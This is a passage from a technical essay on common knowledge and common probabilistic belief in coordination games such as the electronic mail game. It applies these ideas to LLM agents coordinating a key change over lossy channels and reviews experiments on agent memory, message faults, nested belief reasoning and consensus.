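The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different approximation to common knowledge in the same year. They kept the infinitely many levels but replaced knowledge with a high probability. Their term is common p-belief, but p already stands for the leak in the example, so we use r here. A fact is common r-belief when everyone gives it a probability of at least r, everyone gives a probability of at least r to everyone doing so, and so on.

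Like common knowledge, common r-belief has an equivalent definition without an infinite list. A set of global states is evident r-belief if, in every state in the set, every agent gives the set a probability of at least r. A fact is common r-belief in a state if the state belongs to such a set and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least r throughout the set. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extended Monderer and Samet's proof of this equivalence to agents with uncountably many possible signals.

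*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) considers games with finitely many actions. Suppose that when the payoffs are common knowledge, each agent would do strictly worse by departing alone from a given set of strategies. Then there is a probability r below 1 such that those strategies remain stable whenever the payoffs are common r-belief.

For D and A, any r above 2/3 is enough. Suppose D sends one notice and A does not reply. If the notice arrives, both know there is a leak, A knows that D knows, and D assigns a probability of 0.9 to A having the notice. The state "notice arrived" is therefore evident 0.9-belief, and the leak is common 0.9-belief there. If A changes keys on receiving the notice, D's expected payoff from changing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If D changes keys on finding a leak, A's expected payoff from changing when it has the notice is 1.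 Neither gains by departing from this plan, and both change keys in 90% of leaks.

Never changing keys is also stable, because neither agent gains by being the only one to change. High common belief makes joint action possible, but each agent must still expect the other to follow the better plan.

| What D and A send | Shared knowledge if the messages arrive | Strongest common belief in the leak |
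|---|---|---|
| One notice, no reply | level 1 | 90% |
| One notice and one reply | level 2 | 90% |
| Automatic replies without end | level m after m deliveries | 47% |

The level of shared knowledge measures how many steps separate the actual state from one without a leak, but not how likely the agents think each step is. With a single notice, two steps lead from "notice arrived" to "no leak", but D gives only a 10% chance to the state one step closer. With endless replies, a hundred steps may separate the agents from "no leak", but at each step an agent gives a probability of 10/19 to the state one step closer. Any set of leak states therefore includes one where some agent thinks the true state is probably outside the set, so common belief in a leak never exceeds 9/19, or about 47%. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, contrasts common "almost-knowledge" with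 the "almost-common" knowledge in Rubinstein's game.

Replies cause trouble when they leave every agent waiting for another message, but a single reply does no harm if the exchange ends there. D can wait for the reply before changing keys, and A can be 90% sure that the reply arrived. Both messages get through in 81% of leaks.

### Commitments and shared interests

Morris and Shin show that the result of the electronic mail game also depends on the agents having different interests and deciding after the messages have arrived.

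Suppose D and A commit in advance to a rule: D changes keys whenever it finds a leak, and A changes whenever it receives the notice. D then gets 0.35 on average and A gets 0.45, compared with 0 if they never change. The automatic replies don't interfere because neither agent acts on them. Without a commitment, D would break the rule whenever no reply came, and A would anticipate this. A developer who writes the protocol for both sides can prevent this if the systems reliably follow the protocol.

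Shared interests also help. Suppose both agents lose 2 if only one of them changes keys. If D has received no reply and A will change if it has the notice, D expects −11/19 from changing and 9/19 × −2 = −18/19 from keeping the old key, so it changes. An agent now needs only a 40% probability that the other will change, which is below the 47% common belief that endless replies provide.

Even a high common belief can be too weak when agents choose from a continuous range of actions. Morris and Shin imagine two generals in peacetime who want to meet on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 90% of the time. Each does best by standing at the average of the other's possible positions, weighted by probability. As a result, the distance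 between each general's dry-weather and wet-weather positions is 0.8 times the same distance for the other general. This can be true for both only if both distances are zero, so the generals meet at the same spot whatever the weather.

The same would happen for any forecast that was sometimes wrong. If A and B each chose a continuous setting, such as how strictly to filter requests, and cared mainly about matching each other, they could also end up ignoring good evidence. This problem arises because the agents choose for themselves. Generals who committed to going to one end in dry weather and the other in wet weather would miss each other only one time in ten, and both would be better off on average.

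Uncertain delay has a similar effect. Suppose D's notice always arrives, but takes one or two seconds with equal probability, and D and A have no shared clock. For each second of a leak, an agent gains 1 if both use the new key and loses 2 if it uses the new key alone. If A plans to start y seconds after receiving the notice, D should wait until y + 2 seconds after sending it, when A is sure to have started. If D plans to start x seconds after sending the notice, A should wait until x − 1 seconds after receiving it. No x and y satisfy both x = y + 2 and y = x − 1, so neither agent ever starts. If D instead followed a rule to start one second after sending the notice, and A followed a rule to start on receiving it, they would be out of step for at most one second.

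### Is common knowledge of rationality to blame?

Lederman concludes that coordination does not require common knowledge, although many authors take Rubinstein's game to show that it does. It seems sensible for two generals to attack after, say, seventeen messages, and in experiments on similar games many people do act after a few. Lederman argues that any model that predicts rational agents would never attack must have a false assumption.

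Lederman questions the assumption that the agents have common knowledge, or common belief, that they are rational. In the story of the generals, a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will attack too. If both are rational and aware of their own actions, then whenever they attack, both believe that both are attacking. If both also believe that both are rational and self-aware, then both believe that both have this belief about the attack. Each further level of belief about the attack requires another level of belief in rationality. Common belief in the attack therefore follows only if belief in rationality holds at every level.

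Lederman also shows how rational agents can escape the induction in the electronic mail game. Suppose D may be hasty, meaning that it changes keys on finding a leak without waiting for a reply, even though it expects to lose by this. Otherwise D is cautious and waits for one reply. If A has received the notice and gives a 60% probability to D being hasty, A expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−11/19) = 7/19

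from changing keys, so A changes. A cautious D that has received a reply, and gives a 60% probability to A being ready to change at this point, has the same expected gain. Both can be rational and change keys after two deliveries. They need only doubt whether the other is rational, or whether the other has such doubts. Lederman extends the example so that these doubts appear only at some high level.

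Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people never have common knowledge, and that they coordinate by relying on how others have acted in similar situations. A developer could similarly test how often B changes keys after a notice, instead of working out what B believes about A.

In *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, Thomason (2021) replies that Lederman's intuition about what is sensible ignores risk. The generals should stay where they are if defeat would be catastrophic and victory only moderately good, but they could attack without sending any messages if defeat would be a minor inconvenience and victory a great prize. In cases between these extremes, Thomason thinks people who attack after several messages may be acting out of impatience, like a driver who finally pulls out at a busy junction. He does not find Rubinstein's result surprising for computer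 programs that maximise their payoffs.

Thomason also suggests that how readily people believe something depends on the stakes. Someone may take it for granted that an email arrived, then stop believing it when they realise that missing a deadline would mean a large fine. Similarly, the payoffs in the game determine how confident an agent needs to be before changing. If an agent loses M by changing alone and gains 1 from a joint change, it needs to be at least M/(M + 1) confident that the other will change. This is 67% when M is 2 and 99% when M is 99.

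Thomason argues that a general has no more reason to attack after many messages than at the start. The odds in the electronic mail game stay at 10 to 9, which supports this only if the agents are sure enough of each other's rationality. In Lederman's example, every type of agent changes keys once enough messages have arrived.

Lederman's argument shows that sensible joint action does not always require common knowledge, but it does not contradict Halpern and Moses's theorem, which, as Lederman notes, assumes that neither general ever attacks alone. Lederman's own model includes a situation in which one general does attack alone, and that possibility lets the generals attack without common belief. A developer who must rule out one party acting alone therefore cannot rely on Lederman's argument to avoid the need for common knowledge.

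### People mistake high levels for common knowledge

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested whether people can tell common knowledge from shared knowledge. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. Each must choose between the canteen and their office. If both arrive before 9:00, meeting in the canteen is slightly better than both going to their offices. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. The worst outcomes are going to different places and going to the canteen too late.

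No arrival time makes the canteen completely safe. Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, someone who arrives at 8:40 may have one arriving at 8:50, and so on. Any rule that sends people to the canteen at some arrival times must switch to the office somewhere along this chain, and two colleagues who arrive on either side of the switch will go to different places. The only rule that never splits them is to always go to the office.

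The researchers recruited 680 people online and 122 university students. The online players started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. Players also stated how certain they were that their colleague had made the same choice. Players who chose the highest certainty lost one cent if the two met in the canteen, two cents if both chose the office and $9.21 if they made different choices. If both players had always chosen the office with the highest certainty, each would have kept $9.80. The online players kept $2.36 on average, and more than half lost their whole bonus.

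Players chose the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When one of the two arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs split. Online players chose the canteen a little less often after a split, but this only moved subsequent splits to earlier arrival times.

After the game, the researchers asked which arrival time would make the canteen safe if the colleagues could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that there is no such time, while about three quarters chose a time from 8:30 to 8:50. Asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. In fact, a player who arrives at 8:10 knows that this is level-3 shared knowledge, but not that it is level 4. (Bolander and colleagues count one level more, because they start from each player's knowledge of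 their own arrival time.)

The players' answers are better evidence of confusion than their choices. Both players lose equally if they go to different places, so the canteen is the better choice whenever the colleague will probably go there. At 8:30 the colleague probably would, and the players had no chance to agree on always choosing the office. Bolander and colleagues also acknowledge that players may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. But the question about a safe time did not use the term, and almost everyone got it wrong. An engineer designing a key change could make the same mistake and treat three or four rounds of confirmation as a guarantee.

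### What different safety actions require

An agent with a deterministic protocol acts the same way in all states it cannot distinguish, so if it takes an action only when φ is true, it knows φ whenever it acts. This principle determines how much knowledge many safety actions require.

| Action | What it requires | What can provide it over a lossy channel |
|---|---|---|
| A stops only if there is a leak | A knows p | one delivery |
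| D blocks the old key only after A has stopped | D knows that A has stopped | a reply from A, or an expired lease |
| A restarts only after D has blocked the old key | A knows that D knows that A has stopped | a further message from D |
| A and B change keys, and a split does limited harm | a high enough probability that both change | repeated notices |
| A and B change keys together, and a split must never happen | common knowledge that both are changing | nothing, if the change depends on the notice |

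**Stopping on receipt.** If A must not stop unless there is a leak, the principle requires that A know p (K_A p). A needs no knowledge about D or B, so one delivered notice is enough. If an unnecessary stop does no harm, A can stop without knowing p, as it does when a lease expires.

**Relying on the stop.** Suppose D wants to make the database refuse the old key, but doing so while A is working would damage records. D must first know that A has stopped. If A stops only when it knows p, D must also know that A knows p (K_D K_A p). A's reply gives D this knowledge. If the channel loses the reply, D has to wait, but it does not act unsafely. A does not need to know whether its reply arrived.

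When actions must happen in a fixed order, each further step requires one more level of knowledge about what the other party knows. Suppose D may block the old key only after A has stopped, and A may restart only after D has blocked the key. Before restarting, A must know that D has blocked the key, and therefore that D knew A had stopped. No such sequence requires common knowledge, however long it is.

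A developer can sometimes replace a simultaneous change with a sequence of this kind. D could make the database accept both the old and new keys, ask A and B to switch to the new one, and block the old one after both confirm. If A and B can also work together while using different keys, they never have to act at the same moment. However, the thief can use the old key until the confirmations arrive.

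**Changing keys when a split does intolerable harm.** If neither A nor B may ever change keys alone, a simultaneous change requires common knowledge, which no notice over a lossy channel can provide. Changing at different times does not help if each change must still guarantee the other. D must then find a channel that rules out a split, schedule the change whether or not there is a leak, or redesign the systems to tolerate a split.

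**Changing keys when a split does limited harm.** Suppose a successful change is worth 1 to the developer, a split costs M, and each system independently misses the notice with probability m. If both systems follow a rule to change on receipt, both change with probability (1 − m)² and they split with probability 2m(1 − m). The rule is better than never changing when

M < (1 − m)/(2m).

With one copy of the notice and m = 0.1, a split can be up to 4.5 times as bad as a success is good. With six copies, m falls to one in a million and the limit rises to about 500,000 times. No positive m is small enough for every M, so a split that must never happen is a different case.

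If A and B decide for themselves, each must believe with a probability of at least M/(M + 1) that the other will change. After six copies, the leak is common belief between them with a probability of 99.9999%, which is enough for a joint change if M is at most 999,999. D should not add endless automatic replies to raise A and B's level of shared knowledge.

These figures depend on knowing m. Halpern (2018) notes in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that messages in practice often go missing because of congestion, and that the probability of congestion is extremely hard to characterise. If an adversary can choose which messages to lose, the developer has to compare the harm from a split with the worst-case risk of 1/R after R rounds rather than the average loss rate.

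## Whether AI systems know things in the sense the models assume

The levels calculated so far apply to ideal agents, which remember every message, pass on everything they know, act the same way whenever their local state is the same, and see everything that follows from what they know. Language models do none of this reliably. Some of these shortcomings lower the level of shared knowledge that D, A and B can reach. Others leave the level unchanged, but the agents may not be able to use all the knowledge it represents.

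| Assumption | What language-model agents do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents remember everything | Their software cuts or summarises old text | Lowers the level |
| Messages contain everything the sender knows | They choose what to write | Lowers the level for anything they leave out |
| The local state fixes the action | They choose partly at random | Actions and replies no longer prove knowledge |
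| Agents draw every consequence | Their reasoning stops early or goes wrong | Makes the level an upper limit |

None of this makes common knowledge easier to achieve. Halpern and Moses's theorem assumes only that an agent's knowledge is true and depends on its history, which also holds for agents that forget or reason badly.

### What an agent remembers

The natural choice of local state for a language-model agent is the exact text in its context, plus any files its software shows it. This is well defined but can overstate what the agent knows, because two contexts that differ by a comma count as different local states even if the model treats them alike.

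Agents' software often shortens the context to save space. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), for example, each agent saw a summary of earlier rounds that cut off the other agents' explanations. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents may also forget what others said, ignore each other or read a prohibition as an instruction.

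Suppose D and A have exchanged a hundred acknowledgements, and A's software summarizes A's side of the exchange as "D reported a leak and I confirmed it". This summary fits every state in which A has the notice, so the vertices a1, a2, ... merge into one. From any later edge, one step through the merged vertex leads to d1a1, a second leads to a0d1, and a third leads to d0a0, where there is no leak, so the group never gets past level 2.

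The problem is worse if A's software might delete the whole notice. Even after A replies, D cannot rule out that A is back at a0, which is one step from "no leak". The group then cannot get past level 1, even if A has forgotten nothing. D could prevent this by storing the notice and a count of the acknowledgements where no summary can overwrite them, and by having software show both to A at every step.

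### What agents leave out of their messages

For a single fact such as p, a short notice and numbered acknowledgements are enough. Leaving things out matters more when the agents have to combine what they know. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent a customer's order and another the product's specifications. In the simplest case there are two equally likely types of connector, so each agent gives a 50% probability to a match, whichever type it sees. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but not by exchanging these probabilities. On 60 cases that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and passing on the facts gave 60.

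A and B could miss a leak this way if they exchanged only their estimates of the risk, and not the strange login and the record of the thief's address.

In *AgentsNet* (2025), some agents also followed a strategy throughout without telling their neighbours, and others agreed on one too late to carry it out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the meaning of messages can drift over several rounds with no obvious error at any step. D can avoid much of this by giving notices and replies a fixed format.

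### What happens when the channel fails

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between language-model agents. They tested three small or mid-sized models on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed, though some would have failed anyway. On tasks that the agents completed without faults, a fault caused about 97% of runs to fail if evidence could reach the final decision by only one route. With a second route, 37% to 62% failed, depending on the model.

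The second route helped only if it already carried the missing evidence. In a matched comparison, adding it still fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model fixed at most 4.5%. This supports sending D's notice by separate routes rather than relying on a more capable model to cope when the notice is lost.

When none of the final evidence arrived, every failure with complete records gave an immediate warning. But 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate warning when only part of the evidence arrived, because the remaining text still looked like a normal message.

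So A may have received the notice without learning p. If A replies "message received", D still does not know that A knows p. A's reply should repeat the content of the notice so that D can check it. Zhou and colleagues measured whether the agents completed their tasks, so we cannot tell from their figures how many levels of knowledge the agents had.

### Actions chosen partly at random

The proof that simultaneous action requires common knowledge assumes that an agent's local state determines what it does. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) likewise proves the result only for "conscious" actions, which an agent would take in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Language models generate text partly at random, so their actions do not meet this condition.

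Random choices still do not make a guaranteed simultaneous change possible. Suppose A and B choose randomly and independently, and neither may change keys alone. If A might change, B must be certain to change, or A could change alone. A must then also be certain to change, or B could change alone. Each one's probability of changing is therefore either 0 or 1, so the earlier proof applies.

Randomness causes more splits. If A and B each obey the notice 99% of the time, only one of them changes the key in about 2% of the cases where both have the notice (2 × 0.99 × 0.01). Sending six copies of the notice reduced the risk from lost messages to two in a million, but sending more copies doesn't reduce this 2%. D could remove it by having ordinary software change the key as soon as the notice arrives.

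If A sometimes writes "you reported a leak" without having received the notice, a reply does not prove that A knows p, and the group cannot get past level 1. The program that inserts the notice into A's context could send the reply instead. D would then know that A knows p in the models' sense, because the notice is part of A's local state, but D would not know whether A will act on it.

### Reasoning about what others know

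An agent may have all the information it needs and still fail to work out what follows from it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The questions asked where one character in a story thinks that another thinks (and so on) an object is, and each layer of belief depended on a different event.

| | One layer | Four layers | Five layers |
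|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 73.5% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| With extended reasoning | – | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Extended reasoning to record who saw what, then a program | – | 83.2% | 85.8% |

In two smaller models that You and colleagues examined more closely, at least half of the wrong answers at four layers were correct answers to a shorter question. Similarly, an agent asked what D knows about A's knowledge might report only what D knows.

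The level of shared knowledge depends only on what the agents' local states rule out, so such mistakes do not lower it. But they do mean D cannot assume that A will use level 4 just because A has it. How much A can use depends partly on how long it can reason. When Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code, it looked up 22 of 25 entries correctly, and all 25 when it could reason for up to eight times as long. An urgent key change may not leave A that much time.

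You and colleagues also found that older tests overstate how deeply models reason. In one of them, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions required four separate events. If everyone watches the same event and sees the others watching, that event settles every layer at once. The shortcut that weakens the test is useful to a developer, because a public announcement spares the agents the long chains of reasoning that acknowledgements require.

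### Players with a fixed depth of reasoning

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied how far models reason about other players. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to players one level below. These levels are unrelated to shared knowledge.

Teo tested 360 combinations of settings on the Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each model's answers clustered at one or two points, while people's answers spread over several levels. Making a model's choices more random only scattered its answers around the same point.

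In the other game, players could contribute to a shared pot in each of ten rounds. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose, and even the largest model kept contributing in the last round, although the instructions identified it as the last. Teo notes that frontier models in another study stopped cooperating in the last round, so this may be a limitation of small models.

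If an agent reasons to a fixed depth, acknowledgements beyond some number make no difference to it. That could help in the electronic mail game, where perfectly rational agents never change keys. A level-0 agent might change keys as soon as it learns of the leak. A level-1 D would wait for one reply, and a level-2 A would wait for the message D sends after that reply. Higher levels wait longer, but an agent of any fixed level changes keys after finitely many messages. If the channel failed just before D or A had received enough messages, the other could still change keys alone.

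### Agreement when every message arrives

Berdoz and colleagues tested whether the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B could agree on a number when no messages were lost. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and in each round every agent proposed a number and saw all the proposals. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the agents then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers. Of 600 runs without faulty agents, 41.6% succeeded.

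| Runs without faulty agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible faulty agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions do not mention them | 75.4% |

The agents could have agreed after a single exchange if each had announced its starting number and then adopted the smallest number announced, so a lack of information does not explain these failures. The agents shared no such rule, but a developer could have given them one before deployment.

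The warning about faulty agents lowered success even though there were none. In terms of the models, it added global states in which some messages are lies, so the agents knew less. It may also have made them reluctant to vote to stop, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. When Berdoz and colleagues added real faulty agents, success fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time, and groups rarely settled on a wrong number.

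Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that classical methods can help. They ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Each copy saw only the previous round. Groups often failed to agree even when there were few enough faulty agents for a correct algorithm to succeed. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them, dropping as many from each end as there are faulty agents. With the filter, agreement rose to about 100% when every agent could receive messages from every other. The filter added little on a network with fewer links, where groups already did well.

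The faulty agents were easy to filter out because they pushed their numbers towards the extremes. But the filter also helped when no agents were faulty. When it removed six proposals from each end, all ten groups agreed, compared with six out of ten without it. So part of the benefit came from narrowing the choices of honest agents.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tried a related filter with larger models. Each group had four honest copies of GPT-5, two of the weaker GPT-4o and one adversary, and answered 30 commonsense questions. Each agent scored the others' answers itself and discarded the worst. Average accuracy began at about 69% and ended between 66% and 70%. With an earlier method that relied on the confidence each agent reported, accuracy fell to between 14% and 37%.

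All three experiments measured agreement or accuracy, neither of which shows that the agents knew what the others knew. Agents can agree without communicating. In about 53,000 games, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tended to choose the same option on their own, which helped when they had to match and hurt when they had to choose differently.

### A program that checks what an agent knows

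A developer could leave the reasoning about knowledge to ordinary software. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes an action, and a separate program called the Guard permits it only if a stated condition holds, such as that an agent knows something.

The mathematical model comes from research on gossip. Each agent starts with one secret, and agents call each other in pairs. During a call, the two agents share all the secrets they have. An agent's local state, called its view, is the sequence of its own calls together with the secrets it had after each one.

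Each agent also gives every possible history a positive weight. The probability that agent a assigns to φ is

P_a(φ) = (weight of the histories with a's view where φ is true) / (weight of all histories with a's view).

Agent a knows φ when P_a(φ) = 1. Because every weight is positive, this holds exactly when φ is true in every history the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Changing the weights therefore never changes what an agent knows, or the Guard's decision if the Guard's condition is about knowledge.

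Suppose D has sent one notice over a channel that loses a tenth of its messages. In these terms, P_D(p) = 1, so D knows p. The probability that A has the notice is 0.9, so D does not know that A has it. A Guard that requires this knowledge would stop D from blocking the old key, even if the probability were 0.999999.

Nasiri and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets one agent call another only if it does not yet have the other's secret. The Guard permits the first call between them and denies the second. They prove that a program can always check conditions about facts and about what one agent knows of those facts. This covers rules of the form "D blocks the key only if it knows that A has stopped". The proof does not cover conditions about common knowledge, a minimum probability, or what one agent knows about another's knowledge, as in "A restarts only if it knows that D knows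 that A has stopped".

That gap matters less for a protocol with a fixed maximum number of messages. The proof deals with call histories of any length, so there are infinitely many. With finitely many, a program could build the whole complex and measure the distance to the nearest leak-free state.

The more serious limitation is that calls in this model never fail. Both callers learn that the call took place and what they shared, so this becomes common knowledge between them. To represent D's notice, the model would need calls that only one side knows succeeded. Nasiri and colleagues have also not yet implemented the system.

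A working Guard would keep an exact record of messages and do the reasoning that language models do badly. It could stop A from acting without the required knowledge but could not make A act. If B changes keys and A's model never proposes doing so, the Guard does not prevent the split.

### How to measure the level that agents act on

The closest existing experiment is in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model, each with a different profession, had to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. The list contained a word for each profession, a word related to both and a common unrelated word. Rocca and colleagues varied whether each copy knew the other's profession. If both copies knew, the best choice was the word related to both professions. If only one knew, it was the word for the profession that both copies knew, and if neither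 knew, it was the unrelated word.

Across 14 models and 1,260 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When just one player knew, most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. They often treated their private knowledge as shared. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to consider the other player's knowledge.

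This tests whether agents act on what others know, but the instructions told both players who knew what, so no messages could go missing. In *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, Song and colleagues propose a test that does use messages. Their agents would have to find out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. They would count as having approximate common knowledge when their beliefs agreed, they had acknowledged each other's beliefs and no beliefs had changed for three turns. But all the agents would read the same transcript, so they would have no reason to doubt that a message had arrived. Song and colleagues leave unreliable channels to later work.

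A series of bets could measure the level directly. Suppose D and A exchange automatic acknowledgements as in the electronic mail game, with the same loss rate of 0.1. Each agent may then place any of ten bets. Bet 0 wins if there is a leak. Bet 1 wins if the other agent placed bet 0, bet 2 wins if the other agent placed bet 1, and so on. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet costs 9, so an agent should place a bet only if it is more than 90% sure of winning.

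| Agent | What it has received | Highest bet it should place |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | none |
| D | no reply to the notice | 0 |
| A | the notice | 1 |
| D | one reply | 2 |
| A | the notice and one more message | 3 |
| D | two replies | 4 |

When A has only the notice, for example, it knows that D placed bet 0, so it should place bet 1. The chance that D received the reply and placed bet 1 is only 9/19, so A should not place bet 2. From bet 1 upwards, the highest bet in the table equals the highest level of shared knowledge that the agent knows the group has.

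The bets would reveal two opposite mistakes. An agent that can only reason two steps ahead would stop at bet 2, however many messages it received. An agent that mistakes a few acknowledgements for common knowledge, as many people did in the canteen game, would place all ten bets after two or three messages.

The agents' first partner should be a program that always bets correctly, and the instructions should say so. Otherwise a model might hold back because it doubts its partner's reasoning. The experimenters would also need to pad every transcript to the same length and give the bets neutral names in random order, or the model could bet by habit. They could then replace the program with a copy of the model or with a different model. If two copies did better together than either did with the program, shared habits would be the likely reason. The experimenters could also let the software summarise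 the transcript. Any fall in the highest bet would then measure how many levels the agents lose by forgetting.
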